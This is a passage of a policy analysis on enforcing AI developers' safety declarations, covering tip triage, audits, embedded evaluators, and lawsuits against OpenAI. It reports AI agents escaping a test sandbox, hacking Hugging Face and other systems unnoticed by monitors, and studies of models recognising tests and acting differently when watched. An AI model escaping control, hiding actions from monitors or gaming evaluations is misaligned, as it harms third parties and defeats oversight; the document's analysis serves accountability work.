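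Triage means deciding which tips to pursue first. An official asks whether the danger is urgent, whether the law covers it and whether anyone could check the claim. "Northmoor is reckless" is too vague to investigate. "Northmoor ran its logging test 400 times in March and reported 200 runs" is much better, because an investigator can check it against the logs. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the triage of information about AI incidents among the early choices that will affect how California manages risks for years.

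The office then looks for corroborating evidence that does not depend on the researcher who sent the tip, and it has to do so without exposing the researcher. If only five people saw the first 200 runs and the office requested exactly those logs, Northmoor would know whom to suspect. The office could instead ask for the logs of every safety test since January, or send the same request to several developers. If it regularly sent requests to all developers, the few prompted by a tip would be harder to spot.

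The logs would show how many runs there were, but not whether Northmoor had a good reason to reword the test. To judge that, investigators need dated messages about the rewording, Northmoor's explanation, and someone who understands such tests. They can then drop the matter, ask for a corrected summary, or prepare a case.

The office should tell the researcher what it decides about a tip. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample sent their first tip outside the organisation, but more than 80% sent their last one outside. People who get no result apparently keep trying elsewhere, so a researcher who never gets a reply may take the tip to a newspaper.

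### The SEC's 27,000 tips

The SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips in the 2024 financial year and awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports about 27,000 tips for the following year, when 48 people received a little over $60 million.

These figures do not mean that only one tip in 500 is useful. Many of the people rewarded in 2025 had sent their tips in earlier years, and a tip can help investigators without leading to a penalty large enough for a reward. The total also doesn't show how many people came forward, because two individuals sent about 12,000 of the 2025 tips, an average of 16 a day each. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. The law firm Carlton Fields points out that, without their tips, the SEC received about 11,000 in both 2023 and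 2024. The 2025 figure on the same basis is about 15,000, a rise of roughly a third.

Someone still has to read every tip, and if a first reading takes half an hour, 27,000 tips would take 13,500 hours, or about a year's work for eight people. Tips from the two frequent senders would occupy between three and four of those people. The SEC can permanently bar people who submit three or more frivolous claims for a reward, and it barred five people in 2025. But the rule applies only to reward claims, so it would not stop someone who sent thousands of tips without claiming a reward.

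An office that oversees a few large AI developers should receive far fewer tips from insiders. However, anyone who uses a chatbot could complain to the office, and AI makes plausible complaints easy to write. Grouping tips by sender would save time without ignoring anyone, which matters because a person who is usually wrong may occasionally be right.

### How 1,000 tips produce 19 wrong findings

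Suppose an AI office receives 1,000 tips, of which 50 are true. Its reviewers uphold 80% of the true tips and only 2% of the 950 false ones. They therefore uphold 40 true tips and 19 false ones, so about a third of the tips they uphold are false.

The reviewers make few mistakes, but false tips outnumber true ones by 19 to 1. If half of the 1,000 tips were true, the same reviewers would uphold 400 true tips and 10 false ones, so only about 2% of the tips they upheld would be false. Rejecting obvious nonsense at intake saves time but may not improve accuracy much, because the reviewers would have rejected those tips anyway.

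Corroboration works better. Suppose the office checks the company's logs before making a finding, and the logs support 90% of the true tips that passed the first review and 5% of the false ones. If a second official read the same file instead, that official would also confirm 90% of the true tips, but would confirm half of the false ones because the misleading evidence is still in the file.

| What the office does | True tips upheld | False tips upheld | Share of findings that are wrong |
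|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 40 | 19 | 32% |
| One review, then a check of the logs | 36 | About 1 | 3% |
| One review, then a second reading of the same file | 36 | 9 or 10 | 21% |

Both extra steps lose four true tips, but checking the logs removes nearly all the errors because the logs are independent of the person who sent the tip. This is another reason to make developers keep their logs. The office can also limit the first review to deciding whose logs to request. The 19 innocent companies would then have to hand over some records, which is much better than paying a fine.

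### Why false findings weaken compliance

A company gains nothing by obeying the law if it expects a fine either way. Suppose that a lie by Northmoor has a 15% chance of leading to a tip. If the office upholds 80% of true tips, Northmoor's chance of a fine for lying is 12%. If Northmoor is honest, there is still a 10% chance that someone accuses it falsely. If the office upholds 2% of false tips, Northmoor's chance of a fine when honest is 0.2%. Lying therefore adds 11.8 percentage points to the risk of a fine. If the fine is $600 million, that added risk costs Northmoor about $71 million on average, which is more than the $50 million it would gain by lying.

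On these figures, lying becomes profitable once the office upholds about 37% of false tips, even if it catches as many liars as before. A competent office should easily stay below that rate. But if every honest company faced a false accusation, lying would become profitable once the office upheld just under 4% of false tips. So an office that receives many false tips has to be much more accurate than one that receives few.

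### Penalties for lying in a tip

A legislature could try to reduce false tips by punishing people who knowingly send them. Suppose that a penalty deters 300 of the 950 false tips but also scares off 10 of the 50 people with true ones. After one review, the office would uphold 32 true tips and 13 false ones. About 29% of its findings would be wrong, compared with 32% without the penalty, and it would uphold eight fewer true tips.

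The penalty has so little effect because it leaves the ratio of false to true tips almost unchanged. It also cannot deter honest mistakes, which probably account for many false tips. For example, an engineer who has seen only the second batch of Northmoor's results might mistakenly believe that the company invented them.

Even a penalty that applies only to lies could frighten off Northmoor's researcher. The company might argue that the first batch was defective and accuse the researcher of malice. The penalty should therefore require strong proof that the sender knew the information was false, and a rejected tip should not count as proof. Only public prosecutors should be allowed to seek the penalty, or companies could threaten any critic with it. Paying rewards only for proven violations discourages invented tips without this risk.

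### Illinois's yearly audits

An audit can find a false declaration even if no insider comes forward. From January 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois act must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the developer published its framework, followed it and issued the required reports on its models. METR notes in its comparison of AI laws that the act does not require the auditor to judge whether the models are safe.

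Such an audit might still expose Northmoor. Northmoor's framework sets a 5% limit on failures, so an auditor would have good reason to ask for every run of the logging test. If the framework promised only to "respond appropriately", the auditor might find nothing wrong. By contrast, the EU Code calls for outside evaluators to test the models themselves, at least every six months for the most capable ones. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before a release. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one.

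In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and their fee cannot depend on what they find. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The state could remove that reason by assigning auditors and charging developers for the audits.

The developer must give auditors all reasonably necessary material, but can make them read it on the developer's premises and sign confidentiality agreements. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General, who can ask to see the full version.

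### METR at Anthropic

Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than a yearly auditor, but so far they depend on the company's consent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would get employee-like access. Six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

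METR's work on Anthropic's declaration shows what a checker can add. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

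METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This does not make Anthropic's public statement false, but an outsider with only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

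The public still cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. It was in a weaker position in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text (METR, 2026).

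METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. It announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Donations keep developers from controlling its budget, but cannot guarantee enough evaluators for every company. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December ways for governments to support such work, including funding.

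Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access, and its people are too close to those they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The objection about access is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator that could lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism. Still, METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that the arrangement can produce unwelcome findings.

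### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

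Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise says that Transluce's staff do not have employee-like access. They have six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. They take no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. On those terms, an evaluator who found Northmoor's first 200 runs could tell the board but not the public, because the model was never released.

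Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule is useful because attestation makes the company accountable for what an employee said in a meeting.

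| Check | Who pays | Who can redact | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted report |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, within set categories | METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI, by request | Transluce, except on internal-only models |

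Evaluators also need definite claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around such claims. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, for example, examines whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' control. That question is much harder to settle than whether Northmoor made 200 runs or 400, so precise declarations would also make evaluators more useful.

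### The auditors promised to the White House

Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. Both OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own evaluators, much as developers will choose their auditors in Illinois. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, does not specify who pays the auditor, who can redact the report or whether anyone may publish it, so a company could keep its promise with an audit that only its own managers read.

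In their study of embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every three months. Developers could redact only narrowly and would have to explain any refusal of access. Serious concerns would go first to the company's board. As the practice matures, concerns that the company failed to resolve would then go to a government body.

Lawmakers should not wait for the practice to mature before addressing false declarations. In California, only the Attorney General can sue over Northmoor's sentence, and an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may be reluctant to send that office the evidence. The law could require evaluators to report any false declaration they find, along with the unredacted records that prove it.

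## Bringing a case over a false declaration

An official who has the logs of all 400 of Northmoor's test runs still has to build a case that will hold up in court. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, brought a similar case against a real developer, OpenAI. He sued after its models attacked another company, and part of the suit concerns what OpenAI had told the public about its safeguards.

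### Five things to prove

An enforcer has to prove that the company made a statement, that it was false or misleading, that the point mattered, and that the company had whatever state of mind the law requires. The enforcer also needs a legal power to act.

Only the Attorney General can sue. In Northmoor's case, the statement is easy to prove because the state has the summary. To prove it false, the state needs the framework, which contains the 5% limit, and the logs, which show 22 failures in 400 runs. The limit also shows that the point mattered, since crossing it should have stopped the model from working unsupervised. The best evidence of state of mind would be the manager's messages about rewording the test. A message like "these instructions are ambiguous" suggests good faith, but one like "we need a number under five" does not.

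The state must succeed on all five points. If it had a 90% chance on each and the points were independent, it would win 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of such cases. If the phrase "within the limits of our framework" reduced its chance of proving falsity to 50%, it would win about 33%.

In a civil case, the enforcer usually has to show that its version is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Many cases end in a settlement, in which the company pays without admitting anything.

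### How OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI has acknowledged that in July 2026, while it was testing experimental models in a closed research environment, AI agents running on those models reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI.

Many of the details come from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and no court has tested them. The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that hundreds of agents coordinated it. It also alleges that, during training and experiments, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards that it builds into its public models. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

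OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face, the victim, told it days later. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the same month. By that account, Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI's own monitoring did. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed it.

OpenAI and outsiders then found more cases. The state's list includes attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. Agents also broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI eventually told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure shows that the Hugging Face case was not isolated, though the rate of containment failures can't be calculated without the total number of tests.

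Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act's definition of a critical safety incident may explain why.

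| Type of critical safety incident | How it applies to the attack |
|---|---|
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but the known harm was to computer systems |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that causes death or bodily injury | The agents attacked another company, and again the known harm was not physical |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The attack fell far short of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage |
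| A model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | This needs no injury, but breaking out through a security weakness may not count as deception |

The last type fits best. If the agents hid their actions from OpenAI's monitors, the state could argue that the agents had deceived their developer. OpenAI could reply that the agents had only found a hole in the sandbox. It could also rely on the exclusion for evaluations designed to bring out deception, though that would be a weak argument if the tests were meant to measure hacking skill.

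Lawmakers had limited some of the categories to events that result in harm, so the first widely known escape by AI agents fell outside them. Senator Wiener, the act's author, says Governor Newsom should have signed the broader 2024 bill.

Federal law leaves much the same gap. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. But as Merken and Scarcella explain, a company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm. One bill in Congress would require companies to report attempts by AI to evade human oversight.

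OpenAI did not have to file an incident report, so the state had no report to check for falsehoods and could check only what OpenAI had chosen to say in public.

### What California says was misleading

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. The office sued on 16 November, about four months after the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a separate effort by 15 states to get answers from the company.

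California's complaint invokes two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the rights of the public. The nuisance claim does not depend on any false statement, so it could succeed even if the state failed to prove that OpenAI misled anyone.

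The complaint's introduction calls two kinds of assurance misleading. OpenAI had said that its safeguards included robust monitoring of its models and testing in secure sandboxes. According to the state, it had also assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

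OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Anthropic's incidents support the point about other developers. But they don't refute the claim that OpenAI misled people, because a company can have the same problem as its competitors and still misdescribe its own safeguards.

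| What California must prove | What it has so far | What OpenAI could argue |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | Assurances about monitoring, sandboxes and oversight | The assurances did not cover experimental models, or promised less than the state suggests |
| That it was false or misleading | The escapes, and OpenAI's account of learning about the attack from its victim | A safeguard can fail without the description of it having been false |
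| That it mattered | Damage to outsiders and the risk of more | Customers do not choose a product because of how its maker tests unreleased models |
| State of mind | An allegation that OpenAI knew its testing environment was unsafe | The company missed the signs but did not ignore them |
| Power to sue | The Attorney General's authority under state law | Probably little |

A case will depend heavily on how each assurance was worded. "We monitor our models" can be true even if the company missed an attack, because monitoring can fail. A claim of "constant oversight" is harder to defend if hundreds of agents attacked another company for more than two days before OpenAI knew.

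State of mind matters less under the Unfair Competition Law than under SB 53. A business practice can be fraudulent under the older law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. Whether a company ignored warning signs or missed them could decide a case under SB 53, because of its good-faith exception, but would mainly affect the penalty under the older law. Bonta has already claimed that OpenAI ignored them, writing in a newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*.

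The state could also have used its false advertising law, section 17500, which covers statements that a company knew, or should have known, were untrue or misleading. The California Attorney General cited that law in an unrelated complaint against Hyundai.

The older laws can also cost a company more than SB 53, because courts can count a misleading message many times. The maximum penalty under section 17200 is $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after the state had counted the company's misleading communications about pelvic implants one by one. Nobody yet knows how a court would count assurances about AI safety. The state is also asking for an order to end the dangerous conduct, and if that order delayed testing, it might cost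 OpenAI more than a fine.

### A company that does not answer

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, as *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports. The company allegedly refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it engaged constructively, which contradicts the state's account, and a judge could compare the subpoenas with what the company handed over.

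If OpenAI had told the state that there were only five incidents, the figure of 80 would have proved the statement false. But a company that refuses to give a number has made no statement that can be proved false. In California, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, which takes time. The European Commission can fine developers for incomplete answers without first finding a false statement.

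Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law too. Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, citing among other incidents a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for a court order, because private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law. They must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. The Attorney General does not have to show this, so a public case is easier to bring when a lie has created a risk but has not yet caused a loss.

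### Florida's harder route

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its case concerns harm to people who use ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety while falsely assuring users that the product was safe.

One of the ten counts in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its CEO is fraudulent misrepresentation, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. This is harder to prove than a deceptive business practice because it generally requires evidence that the company knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and that someone relied on it. The state therefore also brought claims under its unfair and deceptive trade practices law, which lets it seek up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC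 Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports.

Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable. If it succeeds, executives would have a stronger reason to check a safety claim before their company publishes it, even if no law requires them to sign it. OpenAI responded to the suit by pointing to new safeguards for minors, including a tool that predicts users' ages.

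### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found a possible breach of SB 53 by reading documents that anyone can download. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the law requires. OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a tier from one to three for each, which would determine the safeguards.

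OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the system cards for these releases gave a tier in any category. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under that framework, it gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". OpenAI said the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit specific legal requirements.

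This answer works better for cyberattacks than for loss of control. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so a rating under it could not replace the missing tier. OpenAI could still argue that it assigned the tiers internally and had not promised to publish them. The Attorney General could test that argument by asking for the dated assessments.

A broken promise of this kind is easier to prove than a lie. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the state would have to show that OpenAI made the promise in its framework and did not keep it, but not that OpenAI had deceived anyone.

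SB 53 also covers OpenAI's reply, because it is a statement about whether the company complies with its framework. But a company that says it is "confident" is expressing an opinion, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had no reasonable basis for that opinion. A statement such as "We assigned all four tiers before each release" would be far easier to check.

The allegations are not official findings. In late September, the California Attorney General's office said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws more broadly. Its November announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), presents the suit against OpenAI as a case about cybersecurity incidents.

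### Earlier cases over exaggerated AI

US authorities have more experience with companies that claim to use AI when they don't, or exaggerate what it can do. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said its AI used clients' data to choose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

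An inspection can establish that a company knew its claims were false, as it did in Delphia's case. The company admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used clients' data in this way, but it kept making similar claims until 2023, so it could hardly call the later ones honest mistakes. The SEC could also rely on a rule against misleading clients, which does not require proof of intent.

In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had claimed that its drive-through ordering system eliminated the need for people to take orders, although staff had to step in on most of them. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers abroad were doing it by hand. Prosecutors have to prove these criminal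 allegations, unlike the SEC's settled findings.

The same month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy, but the detector scored 53% in independent tests on general text, barely better than a coin toss.

| Company | How the falsehood came to light | How long the case took | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
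| Delphia | SEC examiners | More than two years from the examination to the settlement | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | Its claims were public; the SEC did not announce what prompted the case | About a year from the claims to the settlement | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation | Its own later filings acknowledged the use of human workers | About 20 months from the last misleading statements to the settlement | No fine, because of its poor finances |
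| Nate | Journalists reported on the human workers in 2022 | About three years from the report to the charges | Up to 20 years in prison per count for the founder, if convicted |
| Workado | Independent testing | Not public | No fine, but it must have evidence for future claims |

The table shows no insiders, but some may have played a part. The SEC protects whistleblowers' identities, so a tip could have prompted any of its cases without the public knowing.

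The FTC could use the same approach against a developer of frontier models. Merken and Scarcella note that the agency's power over deceptive practices could cover a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. Workado's 98% figure was a precise claim about a product that outsiders could test, whereas only OpenAI's records can show how closely it watched an experimental model.

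Delay is also a bigger problem with frontier models than with investment advice. OpenAI released three models or previews in about three months in 2026. If a case against Northmoor took as long as Delphia's, Northmoor could have replaced the model several times before the state proved that the March summary was false. An early court order to keep the logs and stop using the model without supervision might therefore be more useful than the eventual fine.

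## Where penalties and rewards stop working

Faster courts and larger fines would discourage Northmoor from lying. They would have much less effect if the company believed its own mistaken declaration, had made no promise it could break, or could not pay the fines. Rewards also require an insider who knows what happened and a government that can pay and protect that person.

### Honest mistakes

Suppose Northmoor correctly reports all 400 runs of its logging test, but the model switches off logging far more often once staff use it for real work. One possible reason is that the model recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models recognise tests, explains that this recognition can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

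*SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some in chat and some in control of a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its visible reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. If suspecting a test caused the whole difference, a model that always recognised tests would act unsafely in 24% of laboratory episodes and 39% of episodes in real use. Its developer could then report in good faith a rate that was 15 percentage points too low.

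The suspicion may not have been the cause, because the two groups of episodes could have differed in other ways. *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the correct response to a test, but decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so developers cannot identify every case by reading what it writes. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. OpenAI found that training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

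A larger fine cannot make a company declare something it does not know, but the law can require it to state the limits of its evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit whose result is a restricted claim instead of a general score. Northmoor could then declare how often the model failed, under what conditions, and in how many runs the model mentioned a test.

Lawmakers could also require a correction when later evidence contradicts a declaration. Once Northmoor saw the higher failure rate in its own logs, a penalty could deter it from deliberately staying silent. But neither rule would reveal a danger that nobody knows how to test for.

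### Why developers promise less

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that two outside critics found the wording clear.

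xAI had made a more precise promise in August 2025: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model for coding. Outsiders could spot the conflict because xAI had published a number. A company that expects fines for broken promises has a reason to leave such numbers out.

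Promises that are hard to keep can also put pressure on companies to get particular test results. Under Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had to add safeguards or pause if a model reached certain capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said this requirement created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this pressure as one of the company's justifications, but the main one was that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

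SB 53 gave companies a further reason to separate what they hope to do from what they must do. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher criticises the framework for defining tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The act's duty to follow a framework would not cover a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, though a false claim about that policy could still break the act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

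The broader evidence does not show that SB 53 made frameworks vaguer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share was 78% in revisions before the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and 72% in later ones. Frameworks were already losing commitments before the law, and 12 revisions are too few to isolate its effect.

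The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. When they are included, just under half of all the changes weakened a framework. AI models did much of the coding, and nobody independent of Zhu checked it. Still, some changes clearly made a promise harder to test. One Google DeepMind threshold had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example. The company replaced that threshold with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", though its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

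Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. In the accounts they published of their revisions, they failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu proposes that the developer also list every change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

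Such a list would expose a retreat, but stopping one requires someone other than the developer to set the minimum. Gallagher points to financial reporting, where an expert body overseen by the SEC writes the accounting rules. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who favours SB 53's flexibility, argues that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards.

Lawmakers could meet some of that objection by specifying what companies must report without setting every safety threshold. Northmoor would have to report 22 failures in 400 runs even if its framework contained no 5% limit. It could no longer hide the result by making weaker commitments, but it could keep using the model unless the law required it to stop.

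### Harm that exceeds a company's assets

Even a clear duty backed by a large fine has little effect on a company with no assets left to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they cannot pay the rest. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on safety.

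Suppose Northmoor has assets of $100 billion and one of its models could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A safeguard costing $300 million would reduce the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard would save society $1 billion on average, but it would save Northmoor only $100 million, because the company cannot lose more than its assets. A company concerned only with its finances would not buy the safeguard.

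The same limit weakens the penalty for lying about the danger. If the disaster happened, the victims' claims would take everything Northmoor owned, so a $600 million fine for the false declaration would add nothing. The fine can deter lying only if the authorities are likely to discover the lie before the disaster.

Smaller developers reach this limit sooner. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses $20 billion as a practical test, because insurers could feasibly cover most or all of it. A company valued at $730 billion, the figure Gallagher gives for OpenAI, might survive a $20 billion claim, although its value could collapse after a disaster. A small developer probably would not survive a claim of that size.

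Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap between the harm a developer might cause and what it could pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a liability system for AI modeled on the one for nuclear power. A developer would be liable for certain catastrophes whether or not it was at fault, up to a cap well above its own means, and would have to carry insurance. The cap makes the risk insurable, but gives the developer no financial reason to account for harm above it.

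Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one and charge them different prices. Otherwise, Shavell warned, insurance can weaken the incentive to take care. Northmoor's insurer could count test runs in the logs, but might not know whether the test was too easy. Minimum asset requirements can also keep out firms that have few assets but whose activity would be worthwhile, as Shavell (2005) described in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

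### When a race makes lying worth more

Competition can make a lie worth more than any fine a company could pay. If Northmoor has a 15% chance of getting caught and can lose at most $100 billion, fines can deter only lies worth up to $15 billion. Hiding a result could be worth more than that if disclosing it would make Northmoor lose its lead in a very large market.

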